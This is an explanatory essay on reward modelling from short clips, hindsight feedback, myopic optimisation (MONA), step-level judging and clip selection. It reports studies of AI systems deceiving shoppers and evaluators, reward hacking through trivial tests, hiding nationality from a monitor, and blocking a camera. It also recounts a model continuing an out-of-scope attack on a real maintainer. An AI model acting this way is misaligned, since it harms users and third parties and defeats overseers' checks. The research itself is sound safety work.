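Suppose one robot runs at about 3 metres per second and another at 2. In a two-second clip, the faster robot covers about 6 metres and the slower one about 4, wherever in the run the clip starts. A stumble can make one clip misleading, but more clips will correct for it. Evaluators could therefore use clips of one or two seconds to teach the one-legged robot to hop to the right. Making a language model's writing less toxic, one sentence at a time, is a similar goal.

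### The key and the treasure

Now suppose an agent earns 1 point per step at a treasure, but only if it has already picked up a key. The key is 30 steps from the treasure and clips last 10 steps, so no clip can show the agent at both places. In CoinRun, the clips fitted several goals, whereas here the evaluator knows the goal but cannot tell from a clip at the treasure whether the agent has picked up the key.

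If half the agents filmed at the treasure have the key, a sensible evaluator will value those clips at about 0.5 points per step. A reward model fitted to the labels will then assign about 0.5 per step to any agent standing there, with or without the key. Picking up the key earns nothing within its own clip, so unless evaluators credit what the key makes possible, the trained agent will go straight to the treasure without the key and collect nothing.

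Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether a reward model can learn goals like this from labels on whole trajectories. An ordinary reward model scores a step from the current situation and action alone. Theirs also keeps a memory, h, of the run so far:

return = sum over all steps of R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

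Here s_t is the situation, a_t is the action, and the function δ updates the memory after each step. In the key task, the memory only has to record whether the agent has visited the key. The system learns both R and δ from the total score of each run.

Four of the five test tasks took place on a flat map, where the recorded situation was just the agent's position. One of these was the key task, and in another, the treasure subtracted 1 point per step for the first 50 steps and added 1 point per step afterwards. In the fifth task, a spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

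In the key task, a reward model without memory predicted returns with a mean squared error of 7.76. The three versions with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. Agents trained with the best version and given access to its memory generally performed nearly as well as agents that had the true rewards and the true history. Agents that had the true rewards but no memory did badly, because an agent that cannot tell whether it has the key does not know where to go next.

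The labels came from a program that knew the exact total for every run. Early and colleagues also swapped labels between runs at random to imitate human error. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best version did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels. But people may find it hard to give a numerical score to a 100-step run, and cutting the run into short clips would remove the connection the memory is supposed to learn.

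A designer who knows which part of the history matters can add it to the clip, for example by showing a key icon in the corner. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the human evaluator with an automaton, a simple program that tracks the order of a task's steps and uses it to generate preferences between clips. Both solutions require someone to know in advance which earlier events matter.

### A large loss at the end

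Late outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose two delivery robots each run for 100 steps. Robot P never stops to cool its motor. It earns 1 point per step for 99 steps, then burns out on the last step and loses 200 points. Robot Q works more gently and earns 0.5 points on every step. P's return is 99 − 200 = −101 and Q's is 50, so Q is much better.

An evaluator compares 10-step clips of the two robots and scores only what happens in them. A clip can start at any of 91 positions, and only the clip that starts at the last position includes the burnout. At the other 90, P scores 10 and Q scores 5, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives P a 99.3% chance of being preferred. At the last position, P scores 9 − 200 = −191, and the evaluator picks Q.

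If P loses only 20 points for the burnout, its return is 79 and it is the better robot, but the labels hardly change. P's final clip now scores −11, still so far below 5 that the evaluator would pick P only about once in 9 million comparisons. Only one clip in 91 shows the ending, so labels for the two cases would differ about once in 800 million comparisons.

P and Q are equally good overall when the burnout penalty is 49 points. But labels on 10-step clips are sensitive to the size of the penalty only when it is around 4 points, where P's final clip is worth about the same as Q's. Showing the ending more often would teach the reward model that burnout is bad, but not whether it outweighs the 99 points P earned first.

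Longer clips can help. In the final 50 steps, P scores 29 if the burnout penalty is 20 and −151 if it is 200, compared with 25 for Q. The evaluator would therefore usually pick P in the first case and Q in the second.

Evaluators could also say how much better one clip is than the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a way to fit reward models to these graded answers, which contain more information than a choice between two clips. But an evaluator might answer "much worse" for either burnout, so a graded scale may not be enough. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) argues that even modest numerical feedback can greatly reduce the information lost. In this example, a rough estimate of the repair bill would be enough.

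### An evaluator who sees it coming

Suppose instead that the evaluator knows what each robot will do next and adds the rest of the run to the clip's score. The table shows which robot the evaluator favours at the 91 positions:

| What the evaluator counts | Burnout costs 200 | Burnout costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clip | P at 90, Q at 1 | P at 90, Q at 1 |
| The clip and everything after it | Q at 91 | P at 58, Q at 32, one tie |

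The labels now differ between the two cases. When the burnout penalty is 20, the evaluator still favours Q in late clips because P has already made most of its earnings and the burnout is still to come. Q does do better over the rest of the run, but P does better overall. An evaluator who judged by regret would blame P's early steps only if those steps had made the burnout unavoidable.

An evaluator can favour Q without being certain that P will burn out. Suppose P either burns out and loses 200 or earns nothing on its last step. An evaluator watching the first clip should then favour Q if they think the chance of burnout is above 24.5%. For the last clip that ends before the burnout, the threshold is 2.3%.

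*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people do judge unfinished behaviour by mentally extending it to likely outcomes. In the preference model from *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward for a step also depends on the next few steps, but only those inside the clip, so a clip that stops before the burnout would still leave it out.

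### Ratings before and after the outcome

An agent that talks to evaluators can make their predictions worse. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three options. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the shopper has to ask.

The researchers trained chatbots on two kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, the evaluator compared two chatbots' services before learning how the purchase had turned out. With hindsight feedback, the evaluator first learned whether the product met the shopper's needs. A language model played the shopper and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

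Liang and colleagues scored a purchase −1 if it lacked the required feature, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. After training on immediate feedback, one chatbot received nearly perfect ratings but an average score of −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase can score below 0, at least 71% of its simulated shoppers must have bought something unsuitable. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. After training on hindsight feedback instead, the average score was +0.18.

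The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with chatbots trained in these two ways. People rated the service from 1 to 5 straight after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
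| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost the same, although one chatbot served people much worse.

In the simulations, hindsight helped even when a less accurate model generated the outcomes. Training with the chatbot's own small model as the simulator still led to a positive score of 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot had no incentive to distort the simulation, because its answers to the shopper could not affect the simulated product.

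They also calculate how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, ignoring everything after the interaction can change the comparison by up to 9 points. Seeing 20 further steps reduces this maximum to 1.1, and 40 steps to 0.13. For robot P, whose rewards are not discounted, the evaluator has to see every step to the end.

In an earlier experiment on evaluators with little time, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes each to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and gave 10 students ten minutes to check a program. They compared the evaluators' judgements of two small models before and after the models were trained on human preferences or an imitation of human checks.

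In the programming task, problems had 34 tests on average, but training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. After training, the share of programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely increased. People's error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7%.

On the reading task, one version of the training raised people's error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers also rose, from 41.0% to 65.1%. The time limits were the same before and after training, so lack of time alone cannot explain the increase. The models had learned to make mistakes that a quick check would miss, such as writing programs that failed only on harder tests.

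### The case for optimising over short spans

Showing evaluators the outcome has its own risk, because an agent may learn to fake it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), in which the agent optimises only its next step, while an overseer predicts how useful that step will be later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning picks actions that maximise the current reward plus all expected future rewards. MONA instead picks actions that maximise the current reward plus the overseer's current approval. Under MONA, robot P's overseer would have to notice that the motor is overheating and deduct more than 0.5 points per step, so that Q's gentler steps score higher. If the overseer misses the problem, the agent will learn to behave like P.

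With MONA, the agent has no incentive to follow a multi-step plan whose purpose the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as getting a high return from an undesired plan in which at least two steps are necessary and none is enough alone. They tested MONA on three tasks where this could happen.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its programs scored well on its own tests and badly on separate, more thorough ones. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but did better on the thorough ones.

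In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only the summaries. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

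The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. An agent that optimised one step at a time, with good approval from an overseer, pushed in just one. When the researchers made the overseer's predictions less accurate, the agent needed to optimise over more steps to do well, but they could still find a number of steps at which it didn't learn to block the camera.

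Farquhar and colleagues also let a fixed copy of the loan model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for each summary. The hints about nationality returned because they helped the copy make high-scoring decisions. The researchers cite this as a danger of hindsight feedback, including Liang and colleagues' method, and prefer relying on the overseer's predictions.

Hindsight is useful when people predict badly but can easily check what happened, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. It is less safe when the agent can alter the evidence, as in Camera Dropbox, or when evaluators see only part of the outcome. MONA avoids rewarding a faked outcome but depends on the overseer's predictions, which were the weak point in the shopping experiments.

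MONA also does not prevent cheating in a single step, so the programming model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and printed the right answers. It limits an agent to plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder until after the game, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for those of 2025.

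Good approval may also be hard to produce. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with predictions from a trained model:

| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval did not cheat, but it usually failed to do the task. It trained for only about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might improve the result.

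### Judging the steps of a language-model agent

Evaluators can judge a language-model agent's run after every step or once it is over. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for an agent doing simulated household tasks through text. The judge was JEV, a model that answers questions with a choice or a score instead of written text.

In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the cold mug there, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. When JEV had only the steps up to each action, it scored placing the cold mug 0.79 out of 1 and opening the microwave 0.20. When it had the whole run, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76. Opening the microwave looked unhelpful until the later steps showed that the agent was using it to heat the mug.

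Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model. They varied what JEV saw and whether it had to say if the action helped or if the task would succeed. The table gives the share of tasks the trained agents completed, including a set of online shopping tasks:

| Feedback used in training | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
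| Outcome, plus "will it succeed?" judged from the run so far | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Outcome, plus "did this help?" judged from the run so far | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Outcome, plus "will it succeed?" judged from the whole run | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Outcome, plus "did this help?" judged from the whole run | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Seeing the whole run was useful only when the question was about the individual action. "Will it succeed?" has the same answer for every action in a finished run, so JEV scored actions that achieved part of the task only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was 0.36 when the question was "Did this help?"

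JEV completed only 42.9% of the household tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a judge can recognise useful steps in a finished run without being good at the task. However, the runs had at most 30 actions, and the outcome-only figures came from another paper. The study also measured task success, so it does not address Farquhar and colleagues' concern that agents will learn to fake outcomes.

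A judge that looks only at the end of a run can miss serious faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) created 400 runs of a simulated customer-support agent, 300 of which had one deliberate fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was the same as in a correct run.

A language model given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart. When the same model was given every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. It was much worse at spotting promises that the agent had invented in its reply. It always caught one of the four invented promises but caught the other three only once in 42 cases.

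Checking each step does not settle whether the whole run succeeded. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. Two people labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. In one set of tool-use tasks, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were labelled correct, compared with 91.8% in successful runs.

In these tasks, wrong steps made up 31.9% of failed runs and 3.8% of successful ones. If success and failure are equally likely beforehand, seeing one random correct step raises the odds of success to only 1.4 to 1, while seeing a wrong one raises the odds of failure to about 8 to 1. An evaluator who sees a short, competent stretch of a run has therefore learned little about how the run ended.

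Averaging the step labels can also favour agents that give up. In Fan and colleagues' study, the model that completed the fewest tasks had a relatively high share of correct steps because it stopped early on hard tasks and so had fewer chances to make mistakes. The researchers found that step scores and outcome scores worked better together when choosing the best of several runs.

Long runs can also be hard to judge as a whole. *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports that a judge of long computer tasks has to find the relevant evidence and work out what it means for the user's request. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found that in runs where several agents worked together, judges that read the whole log at once were better at naming the agent responsible for a failure, while judges that read it step by step were better at finding the exact mistake. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) combines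 the two approaches by giving the judge the entire run in one request and asking which part of the task each step advanced or completed.

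## Choosing which clips to show

An evaluator who has no time to watch whole runs can identify the goal much more reliably from well-chosen clips than from random ones. In the earlier example of a 100-step run with one revealing turn, an evaluator who relies on the turn identifies the goal correctly 54% of the time from random 10-step clips, and 90% of the time if every clip includes the turn. The evaluator would need about 20 random clips, each from a different run by the same agent, to have a 90% chance of seeing the turn at least once.

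Choosing clips is difficult because somebody has to know where the turn is. Methods differ mainly in what they use to find it.

### Examples that reveal an objective

Choosing clips is easiest when the agent's objective is already known and the aim is to teach it to people. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, studied this case with a simulated self-driving car whose objective is a weighted sum of five features, including its distance from other cars, its acceleration and its progress. A cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road, but when they have to merge beside another vehicle, the aggressive car speeds up and cuts in, while the cautious one brakes and merges behind.

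The method searches 21,216 traffic situations for the most revealing ones. It assumes viewers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each example. At each step, the algorithm adds the example that most increases the probability these viewers would assign to the car's true objective. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no other example would raise that probability.

How many objectives a viewer can rule out depends on how well they can tell one path from another. Suppose four candidate objectives would make a merging car leave gaps of 10, 11, 14 and 30 metres, and the car leaves 10. A learner that perceives the gap exactly rules out the other three objectives at once. A person who cannot distinguish gaps that differ by less than 5 metres rules out only the 30-metre objective, and needs another clip in which the remaining three lead to visibly different driving.

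Huang and colleagues compared the exact learner with five approximate ones. The approximate learners differed in how they measured the similarity of two paths, and in whether a poor match eliminated an objective or just made it less likely. Each online participant saw the examples chosen for one type of learner, then took six tests. In each test, they picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

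After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, 161 remained. The best approximate model ruled out an objective when the ideal path for it was physically far from the path shown. People taught with this model scored higher than people taught with the exact model (p = 0.025). The algorithm had chosen just one example for the exact model. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. Showing more examples did not in itself help, since the number of examples barely correlated with people's scores (0.03).

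However, carefully chosen examples were not clearly better than random ones. A further 28 people watched eight random examples, and the advantage of the best model's examples over these was not significant (p = 0.23). The researchers found that people had learned the car's habits as well as its objectives. Someone who saw the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to expect it always to merge in front. These people did worse on the kind of merge they had not seen than people who had seen neither kind.

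Huang and colleagues therefore made the algorithm cover every type of manoeuvre as well. The best model then did significantly better than random examples (p = 0.049), while random examples with the same coverage did not (p = 0.159). The researchers had tried several models and comparisons, so a p-value this close to 0.05 is weak evidence. There is stronger evidence that missing cases are a problem, because scores had a correlation of 0.83 with a count of helpful examples that penalised one-sided ones. An evaluator who sees only an agent's most striking choices could likewise mistake them for its usual behaviour.

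### Moments that matter to the agent

The designers of a half-trained agent do not know its objective, so they cannot use this method directly. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the agent's own estimates to find revealing moments. Many agents estimate an *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the return they expect after taking action a in situation s. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and worst of these values:

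importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Suppose the four moves at an open junction have values of 210, 208, 205 and 200. The importance is the difference between the highest and lowest values, which is only 10 here because the choice hardly affects the outcome. Beside a ghost, the values might be 210, 205, 200 and 20, which gives an importance of 190.

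The algorithm selected the five moments it scored as most important from 50 simulated games. It showed each in a 40-step clip that ended ten steps after the moment, so viewers could see the build-up and the result. A variant also avoided near-duplicates by comparing each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping the more important of the two.

Amir and Amir showed people summaries of agents of differing ability and asked them to choose one to play on their behalf. People were significantly more likely to choose the better agent from highlights than from random clips or the first clips of play, and they rated the highlights as more helpful. A highlights variant that avoided near-duplicates improved their choices further.

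The method can fail because an agent's estimates can be wrong in the same way as its behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent's estimates of future reward were much the same whether or not a coin was present. If the coin also made little difference to its action values, the algorithm would have no basis for selecting the moments when the agent ran past a coin, although an evaluator would learn most from those.

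Choosing clips by importance can also leave out small failures that happen often. Suppose a cleaning robot leaves a faint streak at each of 500 steps and loses 1 point each time. The total loss is 500 points, but no single step has an importance above 1, so the summary shows a near-collision with an importance of 190 instead. Adding some random clips would reveal the streaks and show more fairly how the robot usually behaves.

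The formula also counts the worst action even if the agent would never take it. A robot walking safely along a cliff gets a high score at every step because it could jump off. The algorithm builds each agent's summary separately, so the clips of two agents may show different situations, which makes the agents harder to compare.

### Pairs that are too similar

To collect preference labels, a training system has to choose which pairs of clips to show. One common approach is to train several reward models on the same labels and ask evaluators about the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most. If three models give the first clip probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% of being preferred, a label should resolve some of their disagreement. If they give it 95%, 97% and 99%, labelling a different pair is more useful.

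Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, show that this rule can favour clips that are nearly the same. They assume that each reward model estimates the return of every clip with a random error of the same typical size. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these errors change the predicted preference most when the clips are equally good. For example, suppose two reward models misjudge the difference between the clips by 1 point in opposite directions:

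| True difference in return | Predictions of the two models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% and 73% | 46 percentage points |
| 4 | 95% and 99% | 4 percentage points |

The system therefore shows the evaluator the first pair, which gives them the least information to judge from. The argument is weaker if reward models make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, as they often do, because disagreement between them can then indicate something they need to learn.

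Mu and colleagues tested how the similarity of two clips affects human labels. They watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the clip in each pair that better met a stated goal, such as running as fast as possible. They labelled 60 pairs at each of several differences in return. Their labels matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank.

With 60 answers, a match rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is too wide to show exactly where the errors begin. The labellers were the researchers, who knew the tasks well, had written instructions for breaking ties, and did not have to work out what the robot was trying to do. Evaluators without these advantages would probably find similar clips harder.

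Their remedy begins before any labelling. The agent first practises without a reward and learns a range of distinct behaviours, which the researchers call skills. The system then looks for pairs of clips that come from skills with different estimated returns and on which the reward models also disagree. It picks the pair with the highest score:

score = (1 + difference between skills) × (1 + disagreement)

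Both quantities run from 0 to 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference between the skills scores 1 × 2 = 2. A pair with a difference of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7, so the system ranks it higher.

Mu and colleagues measured the effect with an artificial evaluator that guessed whenever the runs behind two clips had similar returns. The table gives the share of pairs it could tell apart:

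| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by skill and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged "cheetah", running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

The gains were large for the two-legged robots and small for the four-legged one. Even with the remedy, the evaluator was guessing on more than half of the pairs in every task. People's labels were also more accurate on pairs chosen this way in a smaller test, which used 20 labels from each of three training runs per method.

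A label on two very different clips adds little if the system could already predict it. The ideal pair is one that the evaluator can judge confidently but whose label the reward models cannot reliably predict. The remedy can also miss such pairs, because it estimates the difference between skills with a reward model that is still being trained. If that model has not learned that dropping a cup is bad, it may score careful and careless ways of carrying one equally.

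### Letting evaluators say they can't tell

Suppose an evaluator can judge 60 of 100 pairs correctly and has no idea about the other 40. If they must choose a clip every time, about 20 of the 100 labels will be wrong. If they can answer "can't tell" and the system discards those pairs, 60 correct labels remain. In the video experiments described earlier, losing half the labels did less damage than reversing 40% of the decisive ones, so the smaller set may well be more useful.

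"Can't tell" also differs from a tie. Suppose one robot arm is reaching for a cup and another for a plate, but both clips end before the evaluator can see which is which. Recording a tie could wrongly teach the reward model that the two reaches are equally good, while discarding the pair avoids that error. Christiano and colleagues' system kept ties as training data and discarded pairs that evaluators said they couldn't compare.

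Designers can use the discarded pairs too. If most of them come from one camera angle or stop at the same point in the task, that is a reason to move the camera or extend the clips. But if evaluators skip every difficult situation, the reward model will have no labels for those situations. The option to skip also doesn't prevent confident mistakes, like those of the viewers who saw the dot in the maze head for the gap and thought they knew where it was going.

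### When people step in

A preference label applies to a whole clip and does not show which moment decided it. A correction happens at a specific moment, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examined whether that timing helps a robot infer what a person wants. The study used 3,585 corrections by 120 people in the shape-placing task described earlier.

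Their first model estimates how likely a person is to step in at each moment, given the arm's planned path and a possible goal. Bayes' rule then turns the time when the person steps in into evidence about the goal. Suppose the arm begins to veer from the red hole towards the blue one, and the person grabs it at once. If people would do this 30% of the time when they want red and 5% of the time when they want blue, the timing alone favours red by 6 to 1.

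A second model uses the place where the person grabbed the arm and the direction in which they first pushed it. Wang and colleagues combined the two models and compared the inferred goals with the positions where a shape would really drop into its hole:

| Corrections included | Most accurate inference from the start of a correction |
|---|---|
| Those in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path | Timing and position together |
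| All corrections | Position alone |

Many people waited to grab the arm until it was almost at its destination. By then, where they grabbed it already revealed the goal, and the timing added only noise. Timing also did not help once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the right hole.

Timing is most useful when other evidence is incomplete, as it is in a short clip. An evaluator could press a button at the moment a clip goes wrong, which would give the training system more information than a preference alone. This idea still needs testing, and the meaning of a press would depend on the evaluator. Wang and colleagues predicted corrections better with seven features of the arm's motion than with its efficiency alone, so people were reacting to more than wasted movement.

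### Changing the situation

All these methods choose among things the agent has already done, or would do in situations the designer has prepared. They cannot help if the agent would behave the same way in all those situations whichever of the possible goals it had. For example, no clip from CoinRun's training levels could show whether the agent's goal was to reach the coin, but clips from levels where the coin had been moved could.

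The same approach can separate goals from beliefs. In the earlier example, a second clip of the agent walking past the shop would not show whether it wants nothing there or thinks the shop is closed. But if someone puts up a large "open" sign and the agent still walks past, the second explanation becomes less likely. This test depends on the agent noticing the sign and believing it.

A simulator makes such tests easier because the evaluator can return an agent to the moment before a choice, change one thing and run the agent again. If the agent acts partly at random, the evaluator needs to run it several times with and without the change, and compare how often it makes each choice.

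### Replaying an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used this approach after an incident in July 2026. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations.

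In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. The record therefore fitted at least two explanations. The model might have made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real, or it might have carried on even then. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published in October, summarises AISI's inquiry. The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

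The researchers restarted the model from just before a key step, when it was working from a written summary of its earlier progress that they could edit. They first replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. Then they added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, with another program imitating the internet so nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the same situation.

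With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation for a further step as continuing. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This rules out a simple lack of information as the explanation. If the model had carried on only because it hadn't been told that the maintainer was real, the clarifications should have stopped it. With no refusals in 25 runs, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 11%, but that is far below what we would expect if the model had made an honest mistake. Its direct answers also show that it could judge the situation correctly when asked.

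The results do not rule out that Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was simulated, despite evidence to the contrary. It sometimes kept saying this after its notes contradicted it, and when the researchers questioned it after each step, it gave that answer more often as the task went on. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They found that its mistaken arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but they lacked the training details needed to check.

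Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

The researchers also tested a wider range of situations, using 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most 8% for the other six models. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

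Runs without an attack were ambiguous as well. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. An evaluator who saw only their actions might give both models the same credit, although Mythos 5 might have attacked if it had been easier. This comparison relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

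Anthropic's later models attacked much less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that respects the limits of its task and one that behaves well only when it suspects a test would both hold back in these scenarios, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.
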